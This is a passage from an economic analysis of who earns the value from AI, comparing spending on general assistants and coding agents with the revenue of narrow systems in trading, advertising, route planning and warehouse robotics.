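The rows seem to match across the two years. 岳 describes the 2026 "chatbots" as business chatbots and productivity assistants, and reports that spending on them tripled, which fits a rise from $8.4 billion to $25.0 billion. But the category is a little too broad, because in 2025 it included $750 million for platforms where businesses build agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, and $450 million for tools such as Granola, which takes meeting notes. Removing both would lower the 2025 general share from 44%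 to 38%.

Coding tools have changed more than chatbots. In 2025 more than half of coding spending went to code completion, in which the software suggests the next few lines and a programmer accepts or rejects them. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents from developers of general-purpose models, took in $24 billion of the $34 billion spent on coding tools. Both would count as general by Staufer and colleagues' test of what a product can do in practice. If the other $10 billion counts as specialised, the general share of application spending is 63%. General assistants have a majority of application spending as long as at least 40% of coding spending counts as general.

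That 63% is reasonable evidence of which products businesses buy, but weaker evidence that they want a system that can do many things, since most buyers of Claude Code presumably want software written. A general system has won one very large market, which suits AI unusually well because an agent can run its code to see whether it works.

Applications are also less than half of the total. Most of the other $99.5 billion probably pays for access to models through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. A business might use one to build a claims sorter or a chatbot for its whole staff, and the two uses aren't separated in the spending figures. General assistants would receive 14% of the $177 billion if coding and everything built through APIs were counted as specialised, and 90% if it were all counted as general.

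Some of this money is probably also counted twice, once when Cursor, a coding start-up, sells a subscription and again when it pays Anthropic to use its model.

### How much of it pays for AI that acts?

Much of the spending goes to AI that only assists people. In 2025, 86% of spending on horizontal products went to "copilots" such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot. Tully and colleagues also found that only 16% of the systems businesses had deployed were true agents, in which the model planned, acted, observed the result and adapted. Most followed a fixed sequence of steps.

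Agents now account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, and their traffic there has increased 37-fold since February 2026. But developers choose to use OpenRouter, so its customers may not resemble the average business. Tokens also measure only how much text a model processes and, as THE Journal notes, an agent that retries a job uses more tokens without necessarily producing more value.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. If assistants were already serving the long tail of small tasks, we would expect the opposite pattern, because small firms have the most to gain from a shared general system.

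Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with coding agents. Suppose a haulage firm uses Claude Code to write a scheduling program instead of paying $50,000 a year for one. The vendor loses a sale, Anthropic gains a much smaller one, and the firm runs a narrow program that doesn't appear in market estimates. Spending data would credit the general assistant, even though the narrow program does the scheduling every day.

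### Checking the estimates against company accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It had 11,900 customers each worth more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was about $10 billion, half of it from businesses.

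These accounts allow a rough check on Menlo, which credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with $122.7 billion of business spending, or 69% of the total. Multiplying the quarterly figures by four gives $67 billion a year for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI's business customers. That makes $87 billion, even if every Anthropic customer is a business. The missing $36 billion would have to come from three places:

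- Sales grew during the quarter, so September's run rate was higher than the average. At Anthropic's growth rate, this could add about $8 billion to its figure.
- OpenAI records only its own share of some sales through cloud providers, while a survey of buyers would pick up the full price.
- Google also sells AI to businesses, but Menlo gives it only 9% of API spending.

Together these could close the gap, though Menlo's total looks a little high. The shares by category could still be about right.

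Anthropic sells one of the most general AI systems available, but it earns much of its money from coding. At the end of 2025, Tully and colleagues estimated that it had 54% of the coding market, against 21% for OpenAI, and attributed Anthropic's rise largely to that lead. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex together take in $24 billion a year, so Claude Code can account for at most about 36% of Anthropic's revenue. Coding start-ups also pay to run Claude inside their own products, so coding accounts for a larger share of revenue than Claude Code alone.

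OpenAI's other $5 billion a quarter doesn't appear in a survey of businesses. If it comes from consumers who use ChatGPT, it adds $20 billion a year to spending on general assistants. Their share of application spending would then rise from 32% to 46% if coding is counted as specialised, or from 76% to 81% if coding is counted as general. But many of those consumers only ask questions, so much of this revenue doesn't come from autonomous work.

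### The missing narrow systems

Menlo's figures mostly exclude spending on older narrow systems because Menlo set out to measure generative AI. Its estimate was the smallest of those behind the fortyfold spread that Dubach found for 2025. The others come from the research firms IDC and Gartner, and from adding up the revenue that AI vendors disclose.

| Estimate for 2025 | Total | What it covers |
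|---|---|---|
| **Menlo** | $37 billion | Generative AI bought by American businesses |
| **Sum of vendors' revenue** | $100–135 billion | Disclosed AI revenue worldwide, annualised, without chips or resales |
| **IDC** | $307 billion | AI software, services and hardware for businesses, including older kinds of AI |
| **Gartner** | $1,478 billion | All AI spending, including phones, PCs, servers and chips |

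Menlo's older report put 2025 spending on generative AI at $37 billion, but Menlo now puts it at $33 billion. The $4 billion difference matches what the older report counted as infrastructure for training models, which the newer series seems to leave out.

Gartner's total doesn't help much in comparing general and narrow AI because it includes $298 billion for smartphones with generative AI features. That is 21 times Gartner's figure of $14.2 billion for generative models themselves.

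IDC's more informative estimate is that generative AI made up only about 17% of AI spending in 2024 and would reach 32% by 2028. Even if the share had already been 32% in 2025, more than $200 billion of that year's total would have gone to older kinds of AI, more than five times Menlo's entire figure. Most of those older systems do one kind of task, such as flagging a suspicious payment or forecasting demand. This is decent evidence that narrow systems still received most business spending on AI in 2025. It doesn't show that they received most spending on *autonomous* AI, because many of them give a forecast to a person who then decides what to do. Spending on generative AI has also since grown about fivefold, far faster than IDC expected.

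Even IDC's total covers only what businesses pay for AI, so it misses what trading algorithms and advertising systems earn for their owners.

Menlo's data can't show whether value comes from general-purpose models or from models built for one task, because nearly everything in its sample runs on a general-purpose model. The general share would be close to 100% whatever businesses preferred. In 2025 Menlo also left out AI features inside existing software, such as the assistant in Intuit's accounting programs. Those features mostly belong to specialised products, so leaving them out makes general assistants look more important than they are.

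### Why inventors often lose the profits

Revenue shows who receives the money first, which may not be who keeps it. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece argued that an invention usually needs other things before it is worth anything to a customer, such as factories, a sales force or people who can repair it. He called these complementary assets. If rivals can easily copy the invention, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to copy.

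One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI invented and began selling in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing as well as the machine, and competitors such as General Electric were better placed to provide them. EMI left the business within about eight years.

Business software fits this pattern well in some departments. ServiceNow, whose programs already hold many companies' IT requests, receives 91% of AI spending in IT. Workday, which stores employee records, receives 68% of AI spending in human resources. A start-up could rent the same general-purpose model as either company, but it would not have the records or permission to change them. Menlo found little sign that companies are replacing such systems with AI.

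These are small markets, though. By SaaStr's account of the survey, businesses spend $1.6 billion on AI for IT and $0.9 billion on AI for human resources. ServiceNow's and Workday's shares of these markets together come to about $2.1 billion, or just over 1% of the $177 billion.

Coding is a much larger market, and Teece's theory explains it less well. Microsoft owned GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, and released GitHub Copilot before its main rivals. Cursor still took many of Copilot's customers by adding useful features faster and by letting programmers switch to the best new model on the day it came out. Then the model developers took the lead from Cursor and the other start-ups. Spending on the model developers' own coding agents rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. The rest of the market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, but its share of spending fell from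 more than three quarters to less than a third.

Programmers apparently valued a better model more than Microsoft's complementary assets. That may be because they can easily try a new tool and quickly see whether its code works. A hospital or a payroll department can't switch tools as easily.

### Can the model developers keep their share?

The three largest developers' share of deployment spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year. Over the same period, their existing products lost value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1.00 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two.

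A developer that stopped improving its model would have to sell 13 times as much work each year to keep its revenue steady. Developers avoid this by releasing better models that customers will pay more for. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. So the developers' high share comes from a lead that lasts months, and they have to pay to renew it with every new model.

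Staying ahead is very expensive. Menlo calculates that every dollar spent on developing models this year generates $1.70 of revenue, but that includes sales by companies that develop no models. 岳 gives annual spending on model development as $102.5 billion, so the three developers' revenue from businesses is only about $1.20 for each dollar of that spending. They also pay to run the models, although they earn extra revenue from consumers.

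Anthropic is profitable by its preferred measure, adjusted operating margin, which was 10% in the first half of 2026 and 11% in the third quarter. This measure leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, so it makes the company look more profitable than it is. Anthropic's official loss of $80 billion in the first half came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. If all three developers had a margin of 10%, they would keep about $12 billion a year, or 7% of deployment spending.

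Much of the rest goes to the owners of data centres. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent 48% of it, $5.6 billion, on computing. It has also signed contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. It can't cancel about 70% of these contracts by value, so the suppliers will be entitled to most of their money even if the price of AI falls faster than Anthropic expects.

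Chipmakers have done even better so far. Dubach found that the data-centre chip businesses of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had combined revenue of $254 billion a year in 2025, about four times the AI revenue from businesses that he could trace to audited or similarly reliable disclosures. Much of the chip revenue comes from companies investing in future AI sales, so chipmakers can't keep earning so much more than end customers spend on AI unless those sales arrive.

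Open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Anyone with suitable hardware can run one, so companies that offer the same model have to compete on price. Over the past year, their share of American businesses' token use rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The prices 岳 reports explain the difference. A million tokens cost an average of $0.13 on open-weight models and $0.70 on closed ones:

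**open-weight share of spending = (19% × $0.13) / (19% × $0.13 + 81% × $0.70) ≈ 4%**

Businesses would have paid about 18% more in total if they had bought their open-weight tokens at closed-model prices. Some of that difference is a real saving, but some of it reflects businesses giving easier work to cheaper models.

Spending understates how much open-weight models matter, because it is low partly as a result of how much value they leave with users. They also limit what the leading developers can charge for any task that an open-weight model does well enough. Businesses still buy 81% of their tokens at more than five times the price of open-weight models, which suggests that these models are currently not good enough for many tasks.

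No single developer's position looks secure. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Chinese models accounted for about a tenth of businesses' open-weight use in 2025 and 89% of their spending on open-weight models in 2026. The leading developers as a group could keep a large share of revenue for years, but competition among them would still push their profits down.

### What the users keep

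History suggests that sellers will keep a small part of the value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only about 2% of the social return on their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers as lower prices and better products.

Inventors can end up with such a low share even if they start with a much higher one. Suppose an invention is worth $100 a year to society for 20 years, and its inventor keeps $20 of that in the first year. If imitation then halves the inventor's income every year, the inventor receives just under $40 in total, or about 2% of the invention's $2,000 value to society. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by much more than half each year.

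Nordhaus's figure is an economy-wide average, and a few companies with strong patents or loyal customers have kept a far larger share. AI developers might also keep more if their lead let them automate their own research and pull further ahead of imitators. But the evidence from consumers fits the historical pattern. If we add the consumer surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for American chatbot users to the main developers' consumer revenue, users keep at least 92% of the total, and the developers must pay their costs out of the rest.

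Nobody has measured the same split for businesses. According to Menlo, 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets and about 23% from labour and other budgets. Menlo takes the new budgets as evidence that AI is creating value across the economy. But a new budget reduces a business's profit until the AI produces something worth more than it costs. The average business spent about 2.5 times what it had planned, though the median business spent only 1.2 times its plan. The overspending could mean that the tools were worth buying more of or that agents cost more than expected.

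Still, users together probably capture more than half of the value that generative AI creates, because sellers compete hard, prices fall quickly, and even a leading developer's adjusted profit is only about a tenth of its revenue. The same reasoning applies to businesses using general assistants and those using specialised products.

"Users" includes workers, employers and customers, whose interests differ. McKinsey found that organisations are still trying to capture more of the benefit their workers get from using AI on their own. An analyst who finishes a day's report by noon might take on more work, which benefits the employer, or might go home early. If every firm in an industry gets the same saving, competition will make them pass much of it on to customers. For example, an insurer that sorts claims more cheaply than its rivals earns a higher profit, but once they have the same system,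 competition will lower premiums.

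## How much do automated trading and advertising systems earn?

The most lucrative systems missing from estimates of the AI market are those that trade securities and those that choose advertisements. Both are narrow because their models are trained to predict one kind of thing, such as a price or a click. They act without anyone approving each decision, and they were earning billions of dollars a year long before anyone sold a general assistant.

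### How a market maker earns money

A market maker is a firm that offers to both buy and sell the same stock. Suppose its program offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01. If one investor sells the firm 100 shares and another buys them a moment later, the firm earns 2 cents a share, or $2. The gap between the two prices is called the spread, and investors pay it because they want to trade now instead of waiting for each other.

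Buyers and sellers rarely arrive in equal numbers. If the firm ends up holding 500 shares, it loses $500 for every dollar that the price falls, so the program shifts its own prices to get rid of them. In a standard model that Marco Avellaneda and Sasha Stoikov published in 2008, the firm centres its two prices on

**market price − q × γ × σ² × τ**

Here *q* is the number of shares the firm holds, *γ* is its dislike of risk, *σ²* measures how much the price varies, and *τ* is the time left in the trading period. If the last three multiply to $0.00002, holding 500 shares lowers the centre by one cent. The firm then buys at $99.98 and sells at $100.00, which attracts buyers and puts off sellers.

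A market maker also loses money to customers who know more than it does. Suppose it earns 1 cent a share, half the spread, on every trade, but the price then moves 5 cents against it whenever the customer is well informed. If a share *i* of trades is informed, the average profit per share is

**1 cent − 5 cents × i**

The firm earns 0.75 cents per share if 5% of trades are informed, 0.25 cents if 15% are, and nothing if 20% are. This is why market makers pay brokers for the orders of ordinary investors, who rarely know anything the market doesn't. Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged* puts the average payment for share orders at 13.4 cents per hundred shares in the third quarter of 2025. If 5% of retail orders and 15% of exchange orders are informed, a retail order earns the firm half a cent more per share than an exchange order, which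 is well above the average payment of 0.13 cents.

These orders are also private data. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of American retail share trades, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026), so few rivals can match its record of what small investors do. An AI developer couldn't get that record by training a larger model.

### Why nobody approves single trades

When news changes what a share is worth, the market maker has to cancel its existing offers before a faster firm accepts them at the old price. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data show only who won a race, but the messages include failed attempts, so they also show who lost. The sample was 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The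 Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

Trading programs raced each other for the same opportunity about once a minute in each FTSE 100 share, and the races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to anything, which is 20,000 times as long as a race of 10 millionths of a second, so the opportunity would be gone before a trader could read a proposed order. People instead set limits in advance on how much the program may hold or lose, and they can switch it off, although Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 2012 before anyone stopped its faulty software.

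The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2016 that high-frequency trading made up about 55% of US stock trading. That figure leaves out the slower algorithms that pension funds and other investors use to split up large orders, so the automated share of trading is probably well above 55%.

### What the trading firms earn

The largest electronic trading firms are privately held, and most of what is known about their revenue comes from people who have seen their accounts. The 2025 figures below are from Sen (2026), a Reuters report.

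| | Trading revenue in 2025 | Trading revenue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Jane Street** | $39.6 billion | More than $40 billion by mid-August |
| **Hudson River Trading** | $12.3 billion | $11.4 billion in the second quarter alone |
| **Citadel Securities** | $12.2 billion | More than $15 billion in nine months |

The three firms took in $64 billion in 2025, and Jane Street alone took in more from trading than JPMorgan. But not all of that money came from algorithms, because Jane Street's revenue includes gains on long-term investments such as its stake in Anthropic. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) attributes part of the firm's July loss to its stake in a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies, and part to wrong bets on Asian shares. The Anthropic gains and the hedge fund losses are weak evidence about software that trades within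 milliseconds.

Trading firms also have to pay for staff, computers, borrowed money and access to exchanges out of their revenue. Citadel Securities earned about $6.5 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation on revenue of $12.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Hudson River kept $7.4 billion of its $11.4 billion in revenue as net profit, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* (2026). Virtu, a smaller, publicly traded market maker, kept only 24% of its revenue in the same quarter, based on figures in Chmiel's *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips* (2026).

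Hudson River's algorithms, capital and exchange connections would earn very little without each other, so much of its profit is joint, like the saving from the dispatcher's assistant and its route optimiser. One way to isolate the algorithms' part is to calculate how much the firm would lose if it had to use an average competitor's, but no outsider can do that. The gap between Hudson River's margin and Virtu's could reflect better software or more risk taken in a lucky quarter. Hudson River's revenue was more than four times what it had been a year earlier. Better software surely doesn't explain all of that increase, since war and sharp swings in technology shares had given market makers far more business.

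### Private profit and social value

The spread pays for a useful service, but profits from racing are harder to justify. A firm that wins a race by a millionth of a second makes the price accurate only a millionth of a second sooner, which doesn't benefit anyone outside the race.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Each race is worth only about half of the smallest amount by which a price can change, but there are a great many of them. Other investors bear the cost because market makers widen their spreads to cover the races they expect to lose. The researchers estimate this cost at about half a basis point, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade. They calculate that a market designed to prevent races would make trading 17% cheaper. An exchange could prevent them by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and executing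 them together, so that arriving slightly earlier would gain nothing.

The $5 billion is about 8% of the three firms' 2025 revenue, which suggests that races account for a minority of their earnings. We can't subtract it directly from their revenue, because the estimate extrapolates from London in 2015 and covers only shares, while the firms also trade bonds, options and currencies. The rest of their earnings isn't necessarily social value, because the firms also spend heavily on getting ahead of each other, and investors might hardly notice if they all spent half as much.

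The benefit of automated market making is how much less trading costs than it would with human dealers. Spreads fell as markets automated, but in 2001 American exchanges also began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which allowed narrower spreads whether people or software set them.

### Language models as traders

If general assistants could trade as well as these firms, much of their earnings might move to whoever sells the assistants. Researchers have often tested language models as traders, nearly always on choosing which assets to hold for hours or weeks.

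The most careful study is Wang (2026), *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Six models from four vendors each managed a simulated $100,000, choosing once a week among the shares of 56 large American companies. Wang replayed three past periods and showed the models each headline only after the minute it was published. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two groups of cryptocurrency trading agents that their own laboratory ran, one of which traded users' real money. The best result comes from Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, who combined language models with rules that buy shares whose prices have been rising.

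| | Length | Agents' result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2026 period | 217 trading days | −0.6% to 8.1%, depending on the model | 12.1% for a fund tracking the S&P 500 |
| Barton and colleagues, real money | 21 days | 16.2% of 3,505 agents made a profit | None |
| Barton and colleagues, mostly simulated money | 4 days in August 2026 | 41% of trades made money | 50% for small human traders on the same exchange |
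| Jia and colleagues, simulated money | March to August 2026 | 34.5% | 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund |

Wang's agents did lose less than the market when it fell in 2022, but only because they kept about half of their money in cash. To separate skill from such choices, Wang calculated what each portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to common styles, such as growth stocks. Investors call the rest of the return alpha. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The agents tended to buy shares of companies with good news, but they did just as well when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. In the crash of 2020, they sold near the bottom and bought back late.

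The result by Jia and colleagues is less of an exception than it looks, because their account ran with deterministic fallbacks, which are fixed rules that take over from the language models. Its return is therefore mainly evidence about the rules. In Wang's test, a simple trend-following rule made 19.0% in 2026 and beat every model. Neither result is much evidence that a language model's assessment of a share is worth paying for.

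Earlier tests also disagree. *StockBench* (2025) found that most models struggled to beat buying and holding shares, while *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that they often succeeded. But in *When Agents Trade*, one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to 22% depending on which model it used. Luck could explain a lot of these differences, since in Wang's test, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

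Timing errors in a test can also make a losing strategy look profitable. Wang tested a rule that buys after good company news and sells after bad. It appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, because the rule could then trade at 4 p.m. on news published later that evening. With the correct times, it lost 0.07%.

Wang tested only small and mid-sized models, so a stronger one might do better, though there is some evidence against this. Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 situations from their live system and found no reliable difference in the quality of the models' decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test, found that models with high scores on general benchmarks didn't necessarily trade well.

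A model that anyone can rent is also unlikely to earn its users much from trading, because a trader profits by knowing something that isn't yet in the price. If thousands of people ask the same model which shares to buy, their orders move the price until its advice is worth nothing. A model can therefore become much better at finance without making its users any richer, as long as their competitors have it too.

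Trading firms use language models mostly in research. McMurray reports in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that firms train their own and use them to extract signals from messy material such as satellite images. Researchers then build the trading models by applying statistical methods, which can be as simple as linear regression, on a huge scale. The language model therefore helps build the narrow system, and the trading firm keeps the profit.

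### How advertising systems choose an advertisement

Advertising platforms such as Google and Facebook hold an auction each time they have a space to fill. Advertisers usually pay only when somebody clicks, so the platform needs to know how likely a click is as well as how much each advertiser has bid. A model predicts that chance from what the person has searched for, read or bought, and the platform multiplies it by the bid. An invented example shows why the prediction matters:

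| | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank** | $5.00 | 0.3% | 1.5¢ |
| **Shoe shop** | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0¢ |
| **Travel company** | $0.80 | 4% | 3.2¢ |

The travel company wins despite having the lowest bid. Under a common pricing rule, it pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which is 2.0¢ divided by 4%, or 50 cents a click. The platform earns an average of 2.0¢ each time it shows the advertisement. If the platform ranked by bid alone, the bank would win and pay the shoe shop's bid of $2.00 a click, but so few people would click that the platform would earn an average of only 0.6¢ per showing.

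Real platforms add other considerations, such as whether people tend to hide an advertisement, but prediction is central to all of them.

A second system often does the bidding. The shoe shop might tell it to spend $500 a day and pay up to $20 for each sale. If the system predicts that 5% of clicks from a certain kind of person lead to a sale, it bids $1.00 for each of those clicks. If it predicts 2%, it bids 40 cents. It also lowers its bids when the budget is running out too quickly. The bidding happens while the page loads, so the shop's owner chooses the goal but never sees the individual bids.

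### How the revenue compares with general assistants

Google's parent company Alphabet reported $265 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported $161 billion. Both figures are two years old, so comparing them with 2026 figures for general assistants favors the assistants. The figure for assistants below is also on the high side, because it includes all the spending on chatbots and coding tools in Menlo's estimate as general, plus $20 billion a year from ChatGPT's consumers.

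| | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertising at Alphabet and Meta** | $425 billion | 2024 |
| **General assistants** | $79 billion | Annual rate, September 2026 |
| **Three largest trading firms** | $64 billion | 2025 |

Advertising earned more than five times as much as general assistants, and the three trading firms earned nearly as much as the assistants. The gap in profit may be larger. Hedgeweek (2026) reports that Citadel Securities had a net income of $3.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Adding Hudson River's $7.4 billion brings the total to $10.7 billion in three months. At a 10% margin, the three largest AI developers would make a profit of about $12 billion a year on their business revenue.

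But much of the advertising revenue would exist without machine learning. Newspapers sold advertisements for centuries without predicting anybody's behaviour. Someone who searches for "running shoes" has told Google what to advertise, and in 2002 Google was already multiplying bids by click rates, which it could measure by counting clicks. Prediction probably matters more on Facebook, where people scroll without saying what they want.

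The advertising systems would still be worth more to their owners than the revenue from general assistants if losing them would cost Alphabet and Meta more than 19% of their advertising revenue, which seems likely. When Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users, Meta told investors that it would lose about $10 billion in 2022, more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. Meta had lost only some of its data and could still use its models. Losing the models too would presumably cost it far more, at least if competitors kept theirs.

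If every platform lost its models at once, the damage would be smaller, because advertisers would still want to reach customers and would have nowhere better to go. Some of the value is also a transfer. When two similar shoe shops bid to advertise to the same customer, one gains a sale that the other loses, and the platform collects much of the profit through their bids. Society gains when an advertisement leads people to something they wouldn't have found, and when the revenue pays for free services such as search. Not all of the $425 billion is therefore value created by narrow AI, but even a fifth of it would exceed the sales of general assistants.

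Advertising money also helps pay for general-purpose AI. Alphabet, which develops the Gemini models, expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Jane Street loses 15bn as leveraged AI bets collapse in July* (2026). Its advertising business can no longer cover that spending. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was −$5.9 billion in one recent quarter, and in June the company raised about $85 billion by selling shares.

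## How much do automated logistics and driving earn?

Companies that move goods and people use narrow systems to plan delivery routes, direct warehouse robots and drive cars. The gains they report are far smaller than those in trading and advertising. Much of the benefit comes from lower costs, which estimates of the AI market leave out. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

### Route planning at UPS

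UPS uses ORION, a system it began testing in 2003, to set the order of its drivers' stops. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), Holland, Levis and colleagues describe how they and others at the company built it.

A driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day. Even 15 stops have more than a trillion possible orders, so ORION can't check them all. It starts with a workable route and repeatedly changes it, for instance by moving a group of stops to another part of the day, and keeps the changes that lower the cost. It also sometimes accepts a worse route for a while, because small improvements alone may never lead to the best one.

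The first version looked for the cheapest route that met every promised delivery time, and it failed in road tests. The order changed so much from day to day that drivers had to hunt for packages in the van. Some businesses got their deliveries near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting from them. UPS fixed this by adding a penalty for departing from the usual order. ORION now looks for the route with the lowest total of

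**driving cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for leaving the usual order**

Suppose the cheapest route costs $200 but reaches four customers 20 places later each than usual. If ORION adds 10 cents for each place, the total is $208, so it would choose a $206 route that keeps every customer in their usual place.

ORION cost $295 million to build and roll out. UPS has since automated other parts of its business, and its claims about them rest on different kinds of evidence:

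| | Reported result | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| **ORION, up to December 2015** | $320 million saved in total | Company measurement, checked by a separate group under its finance chief |
| **ORION, with all 55,000 US drivers using it** | 100 million fewer miles and $300–400 million saved a year | Forecast made before the rollout was complete |
| **Rerouting during the day, 2021** | 2 to 4 fewer miles per driver | Company claim |
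| **Customs checks on packages entering the US** | Share cleared without human review rose from 21% to 90% in six months | Company claim |
| **Automated sorting sites, July 2026** | About 28% lower cost per package | Trade press report |
| **Reorganisation of the whole network** | About $3 billion saved a year by 2028 | Forecast |

The ORION figures are at least consistent with each other. Saving 100 million miles over 250 working days comes to about 7.3 miles per driver per day. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS valued one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, which makes the saving about $364 million a year. Supply Chain Dive reports that the company later put the reduction at eight miles. But before a depot could start using ORION, its staff had to correct maps and update their data on how long each job took,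 and some of the measured saving may come from that work.

Staff spent an average of six days preparing each route. For 55,000 routes, that is 330,000 days of work, or $132 million at an assumed $400 a day. The work was worthwhile because each route is forecast to save about $6,400 a year. A courier with five vans would save only $32,000 a year, so it could not justify building such a system and would have to buy one from a vendor.

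Replacing ORION with a general assistant would be expensive. O'Shei reported an average cost of $26.54 for Fable 5.2 on benchmark tasks. At that price, planning each route once a day would cost $365 million a year, about as much as UPS expected ORION to save. ORION also recalculates every van's route once a minute during loading, and matching that would cost more. UPS would do better to pay once for an assistant to improve ORION's code.

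ORION isn't fully autonomous. A person still drives the van, and Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can find better routes than ORION does. The 2020 upgrade removed some of the remaining human work. UPS said the upgraded system would recalculate routes during the day as traffic and orders changed. A supervisor no longer has to phone the driver when a customer asks for a pickup.

UPS's more recent projects go beyond the driver's route. AI agents automate 90% of its daily customs clearances, according to PYMNTS (*UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents*, 2026). UPS also says its planning tools finish in an afternoon what used to take engineers months (Constantin, *UPS is building a real-time digital twin of its entire logistics network*, 2026).

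The sorting figures come from RFID世界网's *UPS：年底完成超40亿件RFID包裹的交付* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site. UPS is replacing small manual sites with large automated ones, so some of the 28% may come from the size of the buildings. The $3 billion forecast is for a reorganisation that has also cut 30,000 jobs and will close many sites, and AI would account for only part of that sum.

Automation doesn't guarantee higher profits. UPS's revenue rose in its latest quarter, but its profit fell (Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*). Profit might have fallen further without the automation, but outsiders can't tell.

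### Amazon's warehouse robots

Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of these machines carry shelves of goods to workers, who would otherwise walk to the shelves. A robot that takes the shortest path can still get stuck behind others, so the fleet's speed depends on managing traffic.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes models that learn to predict robot traffic in warehouses from the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots. It compares four designs. The first follows each robot and its neighbours, and the second relates the robots to the warehouse floor. The third represents the floor as an image, and the fourth represents it as a network of connected points.

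Amazon forecast that DeepFleet would make its robots' travel 10% more efficient. The DeepFleet paper tests how well the models predict robot movements, not how much money they save. If the forecast is right, Amazon could do the same work with about 9% fewer robots, or up to 90,000 out of a million. At an illustrative price of $20,000 each, that would save $1.8 billion once over the robots' lifetime.

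Amazon's DeepFleet is a narrow system with several uses inside a warehouse, much as AlphaFold 3 has several uses within biology. Amazon calls the DeepFleet models "foundation models", a term that usually refers to general-purpose models, but their training data covers only robots moving around warehouses.

### Agents that book freight

A freight broker finds trucks, ships or planes for companies with goods to move. Much of the work is reading emails, quoting prices and booking loads, which suits language models. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had done more than 3 million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. In October 2026 it introduced agents for international freight that cut quoting time from days to minutes, according to STAT Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

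Agents could raise a broker's profits by letting each employee handle more loads. Suppose a broker charges a customer $2,000 for a load and pays a trucking company $1,800, for a gross profit of $200. If an employee costs $300 a day and handles 10 loads a day, labor costs $30 per load. If agents let the same employee handle 15, labor costs fall to $20 per load. The broker then keeps an extra $10 per load, although its gross profit per load hasn't changed.

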